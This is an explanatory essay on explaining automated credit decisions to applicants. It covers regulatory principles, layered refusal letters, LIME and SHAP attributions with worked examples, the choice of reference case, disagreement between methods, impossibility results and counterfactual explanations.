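The last principle, "knowledge limits", requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird identification program that, when given a picture of an apple, should report that it found no bird. The same problem is harder to spot in the lender's case. Someone who has never borrowed has no missed payments, so the formula treats them exactly like someone who has repaid loans on time for twenty years. An honest explanation would include the fact that the lender had no payment record to go on.

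Both lists start from the audience and cover the process as well as the outcome, but the British list consists mostly of topics and the American list mostly of qualities. A deployer could therefore cover all six British topics in a document that misdescribes its model. The ICO does ask, under rationale, whether an organisation's explanation tools give accurate information, but that point is easy to overlook among several dozen others. A lender could also satisfy all four American principles without giving the applicant anyone to contact, because Phillips and colleagues treat accountability as a separate property of trustworthy AI.

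Neither list has a heading for what would have changed the outcome, although a refused applicant may want to know this first. The ICO mentions it under impact and fairness. The lists also don't specify what to leave out, and a lender that answered every point in the British guidance would send its applicants a very long explanation.

### Why people want less than everything

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had found about how people explain things to one another. One of his main conclusions was that people want contrastive explanations. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they do not mention the alternative they have in mind.

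The right answer depends on that alternative, even when the formula and the refusal stay the same. An applicant who asks why the lender refused rather than approved the loan should hear about the missed payment. If the same applicant asks why a colleague with the same balance, who also missed a payment, got a loan, the answer is income, because the colleague earns 55,000 and so scored 300 + 220 + 40 − 60 = 500. A lender writing to a refused applicant can usually assume that the alternative is approval, but it should allow for other questions.

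Miller also found that people expect an explanation to pick out one or two of an event's many causes, and that they favour causes that are unusual or that somebody could have controlled. They find a probability less satisfying than a cause. Few applicants would accept "Eight in ten people like you repay" as the reason for a refusal, though it may be useful information.

An explanation that gives only some of the reasons is incomplete, and the party choosing them has its own interests. A lender may prefer to mention a low balance, which nobody will dispute, over a record from a credit agency known for mistakes. Even an honest selection can mislead because, as Selbst and Barocas warn, people tend to treat the reasons for one decision as a general rule. An applicant who hears only about the missed payment may tell friends that this lender rejects anyone who has missed one, even though the colleague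 missed one and still got a loan.

Selecting a few reasons works worst when a model uses many factors that each count for little. Suppose another lender's model has sixty such factors, and each lowered the applicant's score by one point. Four reasons, the most that the American commentary considers helpful, would account for only 4 of the 60 missing points, and correcting all four would raise the score only from 440 to 444. A list of all sixty would be as hard to understand as the model. Selbst and Barocas found neither option satisfactory. They also noticed that after-the-fact explanations are most attractive for such models, because a model may need many factors to predict well.

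A detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to its recipient, while a shorter, clearer one can leave out much of what happened. Phillips and colleagues compare the problem to that of a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in full technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student and differently again to friends.

The usual solution is to layer the explanation. The applicant gets a letter of about a page, the lender provides a full list of factors and points on request, and reviewers and auditors can see the complete record. The letter may omit details, but the layers must not contradict each other. The letter should also say that it is a selection and roughly how much of the result the selection accounts for. With the sixty-factor model, applicants would then know not to expect much from fixing four things.

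Many people will never ask for the second layer of an explanation, so a deployer can put an awkward fact there and still claim to have disclosed it. A reasonable test is that an item belongs in the first layer if knowing it would change what the recipient does. The applicant needs to know where the record of the missed payment came from and the deadline for a review, but doesn't need to know how the lender fitted its weights.

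### One refusal, written three ways

The shortest version of the lender's refusal is a single sentence:

> We cannot offer you a loan because of insufficient credit standing.

The applicant can apply elsewhere or send a general protest, but has no idea what to check or what to change before applying again.

The second version discloses the whole model:

> Score = 300 + 4 × income + 10 × account balance − 60 × missed payments (income and balance in thousands). We require a score of 500.

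This omits the values that the lender put in, so it is less open than it looks. Suppose the applicant believes that they have never missed a payment. They enter an income of 40, a balance of 4 and no missed payments, and get exactly 500, which should have meant approval. They now know that something is wrong, but not what. Even if the lender adds that the score was 440, the applicant cannot tell which value is wrong. The lender may have recorded one missed payment, an income of 25,000 or an overdraft of 2,000, and any one of these mistakes alone would produce 440. An applicant who is uncomfortable with algebra would not even find out that something was wrong.

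A usable letter contains the values as well:

> We have refused your loan application of 12 November because you scored 440 and we lend at 500 or above. A computer calculated your score from three facts, and no member of staff took part in the decision. Everyone starts with 300 points. We added 160 for your income of 40,000, from your application form, and 40 for your account balance of 4,000, from the bank statement you sent us. We subtracted 60 for one missed payment in March 2025, reported by the credit agency. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 500 and we would have approved the loan. With it, an account balance of 10,000 or an income of 55,000 would have been enough. We count missed payments because past borrowers who had missed one repaid us less often than similar borrowers who had not. About eight in ten people with scores near yours repaid their loans. We lend only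 where nine in ten do, because a default costs us far more than a repaid loan earns. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you want us to consider something else, you can write to our loan review team by 15 January. A member of staff who can approve the loan will read what you send and reply within two weeks. If you disagree with the reply, you can complain to the ombudsman.

With this letter, an applicant who finds that the March 2025 entry is false knows that correcting it would have been enough for approval. If the entry is true but the bank was at fault, they know where to send the proof. If they have no grounds for complaint, they can see that saving another 6,000 might be more realistic than earning another 15,000.

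The letter is longer than the formula but easier to understand. A lender that used fifty factors could not list them all like this and would have to select some and present the details in layers. The applicant also has to trust the letter, since nothing in it proves that the lender calculated the score this way.

### Does knowing the rule justify it?

An applicant who has read the third letter may still not know whether 60 points is a reasonable deduction for one missed payment. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who expect explanations to expose bad rules are relying on intuition to judge whether a rule is acceptable once they know what it is.

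Sometimes intuition is enough to spot a flaw in a model. In one case, a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. Asthma patients in the data had indeed done better, but only because they noticed breathing trouble sooner and hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put asthma patients in danger.

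Many of the patterns that a model finds are merely strange. Selbst and Barocas mention a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computers stayed longer in their jobs. It is easy to suppose that these employees think for themselves, but an explanation is not more likely to be true because it is easy to invent. Selbst and Barocas caught themselves doing something similar with a well-known program for telling wolves from huskies, which had relied on snow in the background of the photographs. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and the story would have been equally convincing either way.

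They also object to explanations that mainly tell people how to get a better result next time. Such advice takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the system's designers to the people affected. The third letter's sentence about a balance of 10,000 is open to this criticism.

One proposal is to document how a model's developers made their choices. One lender might build a model to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to find good borrowers whom other lenders overlook. Institutions also use the same score differently. A credit union might have loan officers decide every case in which the predicted chance of default is between 40% and 60%, while another lender automatically refuses everyone above 50%. A predatory lender could even use an ordinary prediction of default to find people with few alternatives and charge them more than their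 risk warrants, which inspecting the model would not reveal.

The objection is correct, and it changes what belongs in each layer. The letter can give a one-sentence reason for counting missed payments, but the evidence that the deduction is fair belongs in documents that auditors and courts can get. These documents should also record why the lender chose to predict default and what other models it tried. Individual explanations still help start that inquiry. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim's observation that when nobody can interpret a model, it is impossible even to discuss whether its use is justified.

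### Can a technical explanation meet a legal standard?

Some lawyers doubt that the output of explanation software can ever count as an explanation in the legal sense. Górski (2026) uses credit scoring to argue this in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. Telling consumers that a lender used AI gives them too little information, and formulas and weights do not help because they do not connect the result to the consumer's situation. A lender that supplies only such material formally complies with the law but leaves the consumer unable to act, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

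Górski proposes instead a justification like those that courts give. A judge sets out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, but is not expected to describe the mental processes behind the decision. A Polish court cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert witness decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank should likewise not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit score.

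The first two versions of the lender's refusal support much of this. Other lawyers have reacted similarly to technical explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts about explanations in a credit case. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

Numbers can still be useful to consumers. In the third letter, the applicant can tell from the 60 points and the threshold of 500 that the missed payment decided the case. The comparison with a judge also has a weakness. A judge's written reasons matter, whatever the judge was privately thinking, because an appeal court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. A credit model will keep deducting 60 points however well the bank argues. If the bank's justification does not match the calculation, the applicant will waste effort disputing something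 that had no effect on the result. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models can present false information as fact. This risk makes it more important to check each draft against the actual calculation.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI systems, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. The law has never required a complete causal account from a loan officer, so it need not require one from software. On this view, a deployer can meet the legal standard by having someone turn the software's output into a letter a layperson can use.

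*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) separates methods that extract information from a model from methods that organise the information for its readers. Most of Górski's complaints concern the second task, which a good writer can do, but only if the extracted information is right. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, found problems with the first task. They derived requirements from several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability, and concluded that each area calls for different properties. Existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them, and fell furthest short on whether an explanation is correct and how confident anyone can be in it.

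The invented lender avoids this difficulty because its model is a sum that people can read, and its letter lists the same points the model used. According to Górski, banks also often choose simple models like this. A lender whose model nobody can read has to estimate the 60 points with a separate method, and if the estimate is wrong, a clearer letter will only make the mistake more convincing.

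## Stating which factors counted and how much

A model that nobody can read may put each applicant's file through hundreds of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and add up the results, so the same missed payment counts for more in some files than in others. To explain a refusal by such a model, a lender has to estimate how far each factor moved the applicant's result from that of a reference case. The number estimated for each factor is called a factor attribution.

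The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Both explain a decision after it is made by running the model many times on altered versions of the file, so they work with any model. A lender doesn't need either method if people can read its model directly.

### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. For a loan applicant, the procedure would be:

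1. Make many variations of the applicant's file, with some of the factors changed in each.
2. Run the model on every variation and record the scores.
3. Weight the variations so that those closest to the real file count most.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, that reproduces the recorded scores as closely as possible.
5. Report the weights in that formula as the explanation.

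LIME finds the formula g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model and π is the closeness weight. L is the sum of the squared differences between the model's scores and the formula's, each multiplied by its closeness weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity, and in practice it can be a limit on how many factors g may use.

The results can be very useful to engineers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94% of posts outside its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

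If someone applied LIME to the invented lender's formula without knowing the weights, they would recover 4, 10 and −60, because the weights are the same in every neighbourhood. If the lender then added a rule that subtracts a further 40 points when an applicant has a missed payment and a balance under 5,000, the applicant who scored 440 would score 400.

The weight LIME gives to the balance now depends on how widely the variations spread. Suppose every variation keeps the missed payment and counts equally. With balances between 3,000 and 5,000, the weight is 10 points per thousand, as before. With balances between 2,000 and 6,000, it is about 21, because the range includes the 40-point step at 5,000, which makes the fitted line steeper. With balances between 0 and 8,000, it is 17. All three weights are correctly calculated, but an applicant who receives one can't tell that the others exist.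 Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind for a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the simple formula fits and telling the user.

### SHAP: dividing up the difference

LIME's weights are rates, such as points per thousand, so by themselves they do not show how much each factor contributed to one person's result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a method called SHAP that calculates these contributions. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member adds. In a loan decision, the factors are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the reference case's score.

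The reference case is an approved customer with an income of 50, a balance of 8 and no missed payments. Under the original formula, this customer scores 580 and the applicant 440. We can attribute the difference by replacing the customer's facts with the applicant's one at a time. Lowering the income from 50 to 40 takes off 40 points, lowering the balance from 8 to 4 takes off another 40, and adding the missed payment takes off 60. The attributions are therefore −40, −40 and −60, which account for the whole difference of 140 points. The order of the replacements does not matter, because each factor contributes separately.

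Under the lender's extra rule, the order of the changes matters. If the balance changes first, it lowers the score by 40 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 100 because it triggers the extra deduction. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the score by 60, and the balance then lowers it by 80. The Shapley value averages each factor's effect over all possible orders, which gives −60 for the balance and −80 for the missed payment. Income still gets −40, and the total of −180 is the difference between 580 and 400.

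The general formula for the attribution of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the attribution of factor i.
- n is the number of factors, here three.
- S is a set of factors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the score of a mixed file that has the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference case's values for the rest.
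- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

The part with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For the balance, the calculation is:

| Factors already replaced (S) | Score before | Score after changing the balance | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 540 | −40 | 1/3 |
| Income | 540 | 500 | −40 | 1/6 |
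| Missed payment | 520 | 440 | −80 | 1/6 |
| Income and missed payment | 480 | 400 | −80 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding up gives −60.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the model's output, they give zero to an absent factor, and a factor's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes more. LIME produces the same values with a particular choice of closeness weights, but not with its usual weights.

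The extra rule takes off 40 points for a combination of two facts, and splitting those points equally between the two facts is a convention. The lender could just as truthfully list "missed payment together with a low balance: −40" as a separate item, which might be clearer to the applicant. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of factors. Three factors make eight possible mixed files, but fifty make more than a quadrillion, so software normally estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

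### The reference case can change the main reason

Baseline Shapley compares an applicant with a single reference case. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed using it to explain credit refusals, partly because it requires only running the model on files that mix the applicant's values with those of the reference case. The lender still has to choose the reference case.

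Suppose that it chooses the average applicant instead of the approved customer. This imaginary person has an income of 60, a balance of 5 and half a missed payment, and scores 560. The refused applicant's attributions under the original formula are now −80, −10 and −30, so the main reason for the refusal is income. Choosing a person who only just passed does not settle the matter either, because people can reach 500 in different ways:

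| Reference case | Score | Income | Balance | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved customer (50, 8, 0) | 580 | −40 | −40 | −60 |
| Average applicant (60, 5, 0.5) | 560 | −80 | −10 | −30 |
| Just passed, with a clean record (40, 4, 0) | 500 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Just passed, with one missed payment (55, 4, 1) | 500 | −60 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows correctly describe the same refusal. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found that different reference cases also explain why several methods based on Shapley values contradict one another. Each method's inventors could cite the proof that Shapley values are unique, but the methods had different reference cases built into their calculations. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference case to suit the question, which is consistent with Miller's findings on contrastive explanations.

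A refused applicant usually wants to know why they weren't approved, so the explanation should compare them with people the lender approved, preferably those who only just passed. The average applicant is a poorer comparison because the average includes people the lender refused. The US commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison.

The lender should commit to a reference case in writing before it sees any results and use the same one for everyone. Otherwise it could pick the case that produces the most convenient reason. Checking that the attributions add up correctly does not prevent this. An exact sum shows that the attributions account for the chosen comparison, but not that the comparison was appropriate (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026).

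Averages cause another problem, because under the lender's extra rule it is unclear whether half a missed payment and a low balance should trigger the deduction. Merrick and Taly avoid this by comparing the applicant with real people one at a time and averaging the results. Suppose there are two, both with an income of 60 and a balance of 5, but only one with a missed payment. Against the person with the clean record, the applicant's attributions are −80 for income, −30 for balance and −80 for the missed payment. Against the other, they are −80, −50 and 0, since both have missed a payment. The averages are −80, −40 and −40. The separate results are worth keeping because they show that income counted equally in both comparisons, while the missed payment counted heavily in one and not at all in the other.

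### Turning the numbers into reasons

Once a lender has calculated the attributions, it must decide how many to report. Under rules from the Federal Reserve Board (2011), American notices based on a credit report generally list up to four key factors, but any fixed number can be arbitrary. When the applicant is compared with the approved customer, income and balance are tied at −40, so a letter that named only two factors would have to leave out one of them for no good reason.

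The letter must also make clear what the numbers add up to. The attributions of −40, −40 and −60 explain the 140-point gap between the applicant and the approved customer, but the applicant was only 60 points short of approval. Someone who read them as a list of things to fix would think they had to fix all three, when a clean payment record alone would have been enough.

Factors that measure nearly the same thing can hide the main reason for a decision. Suppose the lender adds "days overdue in the past year" to its model, and training splits the 60 points for a missed payment equally between the old factor and the new one. Each now has an attribution of −30 relative to the approved customer. Income and balance, at −40 each, move to the top of the list, although the applicant's payment record matters as much as before. Combining the two payment factors as "payment history: −60" restores the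 right order. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) showed that attributions to single factors can fail even for very simple functions if just one group of factors is correlated, but that attributions to groups can succeed.

Grouping factors can hide which one counted against the applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a group of factors about revolving credit, such as credit cards. A bad result for the group does not show whether the applicant owed too much, had a low limit or had used too much of it, and these call for different responses. The lender can use groups to rank the reasons but should then name the specific fact within the group.

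A lender cannot always calculate the attribution for a group of factors by adding up the attributions of its members. For example, a rule might take off 60 points only when income, balance and payment record are all poor. If the lender treats the three factors separately, each gets −20. If it combines income and balance into a single factor called "finances", that factor gets −30 rather than −40, because two factors now share the 60 points instead of three.

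### Factors that stand in for a protected characteristic

Correlation matters most when a factor is closely linked to something like sex or ethnicity. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with an imaginary removals company whose model recommends every man who applies and no women. The model also receives data on whether each applicant is good at lifting, but ignores it. In their data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who is good at lifting, the original version of SHAP splits the credit equally, giving 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. A reader would think the company cared as much about lifting as about sex.

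This happens because this version handles a missing fact by computing the model's expected output given the facts that remain. If the remaining fact is that someone lifts well, they must be a man. Another version, KernelSHAP, fills in missing facts from other people's files, ignoring such connections. It gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting, which correctly describes what the model used.

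The version that credits only the factors the model used is better for a letter to an applicant, and it fits the American requirement to name factors that the creditor actually scored. But it can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender does not record ethnicity but deducts 50 points for living in a district where nearly all residents belong to one ethnic group. KernelSHAP would attribute the 50 points to the district and could attribute nothing to ethnicity, although nearly all the applicants who lost points would belong to that group.

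The letter should therefore name the district instead of hiding it in a group called "stability" or "local conditions". An applicant in Germany, where address data is not allowed in such a score, could then object. An auditor should add ethnicity to the data, where the law permits it, and compare outcomes between groups. The version of SHAP that shares credit between correlated factors can help find suspicious factors, but as the removals example shows, it cannot identify which of them the model used.

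### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations for the same loan disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards approval or refusal.

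Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement. They applied six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to eight models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 1,000 German credit applicants with twenty factors each, and another 4,937 American defendants with seven. They checked whether each pair of methods produced the same most important factors, in the same order and with the same signs. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for several people. The methods generally disagreed more on the credit data, and disagreement tended to increase with model complexity.

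Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For the lender's original formula, a method that reports how fast the score changes with each factor gives 4, 10 and −60, and ranks income last. A method that multiplies these rates by the applicant's values gives 160, 40 and −60, and ranks income first. Both rankings are correct. Krishna and colleagues' results partly fit this interpretation. Methods that report rates agreed well with one another, as did methods that multiply rates by values, but the two groups consistently disagreed with each other.

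People who use explanation methods often have no principled way to choose between them when they conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The reason an applicant is given for a refusal could therefore depend on which method an employee prefers.

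One proposed remedy is to train models so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust, alongside the model's accuracy. Lenders would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial and real data, including credit data. It found that none was best in all conditions and advised choosing a method by the measured accuracy of its explanations instead of its reputation.

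### What an attribution reveals about the model

Readers may infer too much from an attribution, even one that everyone agrees on. Suppose that the applicant and the reference case differ only in income. The applicant has an income of 40 and a score of 440, while the reference case has an income of 50 and a score of 480, so income gets an attribution of −40. In one possible model, the score rises steadily between these incomes. In another, it falls to 420 at an income of 43 and then climbs to 480 at 50. The attribution is the same in both, but a small pay rise would increase the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

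*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. The theorem covers SHAP and any other method that is "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the reference, and "linear", meaning that when a model just adds up separate contributions, each factor's attribution depends only on its own contribution. If the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, any attribution can occur with any model behaviour for cases close to the applicant's. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot count on doing better than a random guess about whether raising a factor would help, or whether the model responds to it at all.

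Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and tested twenty cases per network. To measure each model's actual behavior, they varied one factor at a time and recorded how the output changed, then tried to predict those changes from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and on images every method performed at about chance level.

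The experiments are easier to criticise than the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues used whether a factor's attribution was high or low to predict whether raising that factor would increase the output. This can fail even for a model as simple as the lender's formula. Income has an attribution of −40 because the applicant earns less than the approved customer, yet earning more would raise the score. A careful reader would take the direction of the comparison into account, but the theorem covers any way of reading the attribution, and people do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect. An applicant whose income equalled the reference case's would also get zero for income, although every extra thousand would add 4 points.

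In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked whether an explanation tells people anything about a model that they could not learn from the decision alone. An applicant who knows only their own score cannot tell which of many possible models produced it. Those models could give many different combinations of results for a random sample of other people's files. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it has some chance of ruling out at least one of these combinations.

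By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP's values for one applicant depend on the average score and on files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A deep enough tree can isolate each of the other files in the sample and give it any score without changing those values. Seeing several people's explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative if the applicant knows the tree's maximum depth, because a tree of limited depth cannot make so many exceptions. LIME has a similar limitation, since the same paper shows that rates of change are uninformative about models in which those rates can vary arbitrarily fast.

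This is a strong result, but its assumptions fit lending imperfectly. The proof assumes that factors vary continuously, so two people almost never have the same value, but thousands of applicants have zero missed payments. Every real tree also has a limited depth. If a lender stated the limit, SHAP would count as informative, though perhaps only barely. The definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals, and Günther and colleagues leave that question open.

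### How defenders of attributions reply

Günther and colleagues say their results do not make such explanations wrong or useless. An engineer looking for faults can lose an hour on a misleading clue, as anyone investigating the word "Posting" might have. The researchers worry more about cases where people expect the explanation to be reliable, such as legal disputes.

Lenders can also give people the missing information about the model. If a lender guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, that rules out the model in which a pay rise hurts the applicant. Nair and colleagues list this property, called monotonicity, as desirable in credit models. The applicant would learn the direction of income's effect from the guarantee, and the attribution would only have to show how much income counted in the comparison. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the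 Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending such facts with each explanation, and proves that SHAP is informative when the recipient knows that its values are sufficiently stable among similar people.

The best reply may be that a lender can run the file again without the missed payment and see what the model does, so it does not have to infer the model's behavior from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct testing. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to small changes in ten factors, provided that its output cannot jump too suddenly. That many runs is practical for most credit models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a model with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations of the input. A sensible lender would use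 attributions to pick out the likely reasons, then test each one before putting it in a letter.

### Can an attribution show that the decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods cannot give an applicant sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. In one of their examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval. This seems absurd, and the applicant may well be right that something is wrong with the model. But even then, and even if LIME's formula fits well, this shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere among similar files, as most models are. The lender could still be right about this applicant.

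They reach similar conclusions about two other kinds of explanation, counterfactuals and "anchors", which are rules that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. They think three kinds of evidence that an attribution does not provide are stronger: proof that the lender used false data, relevant facts that the model ignored, and equally good models that would have decided differently.

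The argument is convincing if an explanation has to prove the case by itself, but applicants may not need that much. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a lower standard, under which evidence only has to show a serious possibility of error, which triggers a review. An absurd result from LIME could meet that standard, at least if the lender has checked that LIME's formula fits.

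Attributions can also lead people to the stronger evidence. An applicant who sees an attribution of −60 for a missed payment knows which record to check, though not whether the entry is false. If the lender had compared them with its average applicant, they would have seen −80 for income and might have checked their payslips instead.

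## Stating what would have changed the outcome

An applicant who believes their record wrongly shows a missed payment will want to know whether they would have got the loan without it. A counterfactual explanation answers this directly, because it states a change in the facts that would have produced a different outcome. Like LIME and SHAP, it works even when nobody can interpret the model's inner workings.

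In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions by stating what would have changed the outcome. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They intended counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and change their situation so that the next decision goes better. They wanted organisations to provide these explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human also took part. The CJEU later partly supported this approach in CK's case, suggesting that information of this kind could be sufficient.

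The applicant who scored 440 was 60 points short, and any of these changes would have led to approval:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | 300 + 160 + 40 − 0 = 500 |
| Income of 55 instead of 40 | 300 + 220 + 40 − 60 = 500 |
| Balance of 10 instead of 4 | 300 + 160 + 100 − 60 = 500 |
| Income of 45 and balance of 8 | 300 + 180 + 80 − 60 = 500 |

There are countless others, such as an income of 200, so the lender needs a way to choose.

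### Finding the nearest case

Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces the desired result. When developers train a model, they adjust its weights until its outputs fit the data. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data instead. It looks for the altered file x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real file.
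- f(x′) is the score the model gives the altered file.
- y′ is the target score, here 500.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real file and the altered one.
- λ (lambda) sets how much it matters if the score misses the target.

The software finds the best altered file for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. Searches that start from different random files can produce different altered files, which the lender can offer as alternatives.

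The distance term has to compare thousands in income with thousands in the bank. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k. If it is 10 for income, half of all applicants have incomes within 10 of the median. Suppose that it is 10 for income and 2 for balance among the lender's applicants, but 5 and 6 among those of a competitor that uses the same formula:

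| Change | Distance, lender | Distance, competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Income +15 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Balance +6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Income +5 and balance +4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The lender would tell the applicant to earn 15,000 more and the competitor would tell them to save 6,000, although both models treat this applicant identically. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the scales used to compare such changes reflect how other people's data vary. They would rather measure the money, effort or time a change requires of the applicant, but this differs between people and the lender rarely knows it.

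If more than half of applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the lender has to set the scale by hand. With a scale of 1, removing the missed payment has a distance of 1 and is the nearest change, but with a scale of 0.5, its distance is 2 and the pay rise is nearer. Whether the applicant hears about the entry that may be wrong would then depend on an arbitrary setting.

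Adding up the changes also favours explanations that alter only a few factors, which are easier to understand. If the lender squared each scaled change before adding, the nearest case would have an income of 52 and a balance of 5.2, because several small changes would then give a smaller total than one large one.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction, and the results depended heavily on how they measured distance. With plain squared distances, the search suggested an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, both impossible. With the scaled distance, it changed exam scores but not earlier grades. For the Black students in their examples, it also changed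 their race to white, showing that the network's predictions depended on race.

A counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depended on, so a fact's absence from it does not show that the fact was irrelevant. For example, the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network's predictions for other students depended on race.

### Choosing which change to state

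A counterfactual helps someone contest a decision if the changed fact is already true, and helps them adapt if they can make it true. If the bank made an error and the applicant never missed a payment, "no missed payment" is already true, and the lender should have approved the loan. If they did miss it, they cannot go back and pay on time, so they need to know about income and savings. A counterfactual about income can also give someone grounds to complain, for example if they earn 55,000 but the lender misread the figure on their form as 40,000.

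To help people contest decisions, the lender should test every recorded fact, including those nobody can change, and state any whose correction alone would reverse the decision. Advice about the future should cover only what people can change. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) still uses a distance-based search much like the original, but holds protected demographic traits fixed. That prevents absurd advice, but it would also have prevented the law school search from revealing that race mattered. The lender can run the search twice, once letting every factor vary and once letting only those the applicant can influence vary.

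Listing only the easy changes can also mislead. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals may hide the fact that a decision depended largely on something people cannot change, leaving them to believe that the decision was under their control. Choosing which changes to list also gives the lender power over the applicant. A lender that charges different interest rates could list the changes that would qualify the applicant for an expensive loan and omit those needed for a cheaper one. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding Uncommon Ground* that the simplest way to find out which outcome someone expected is to ask.

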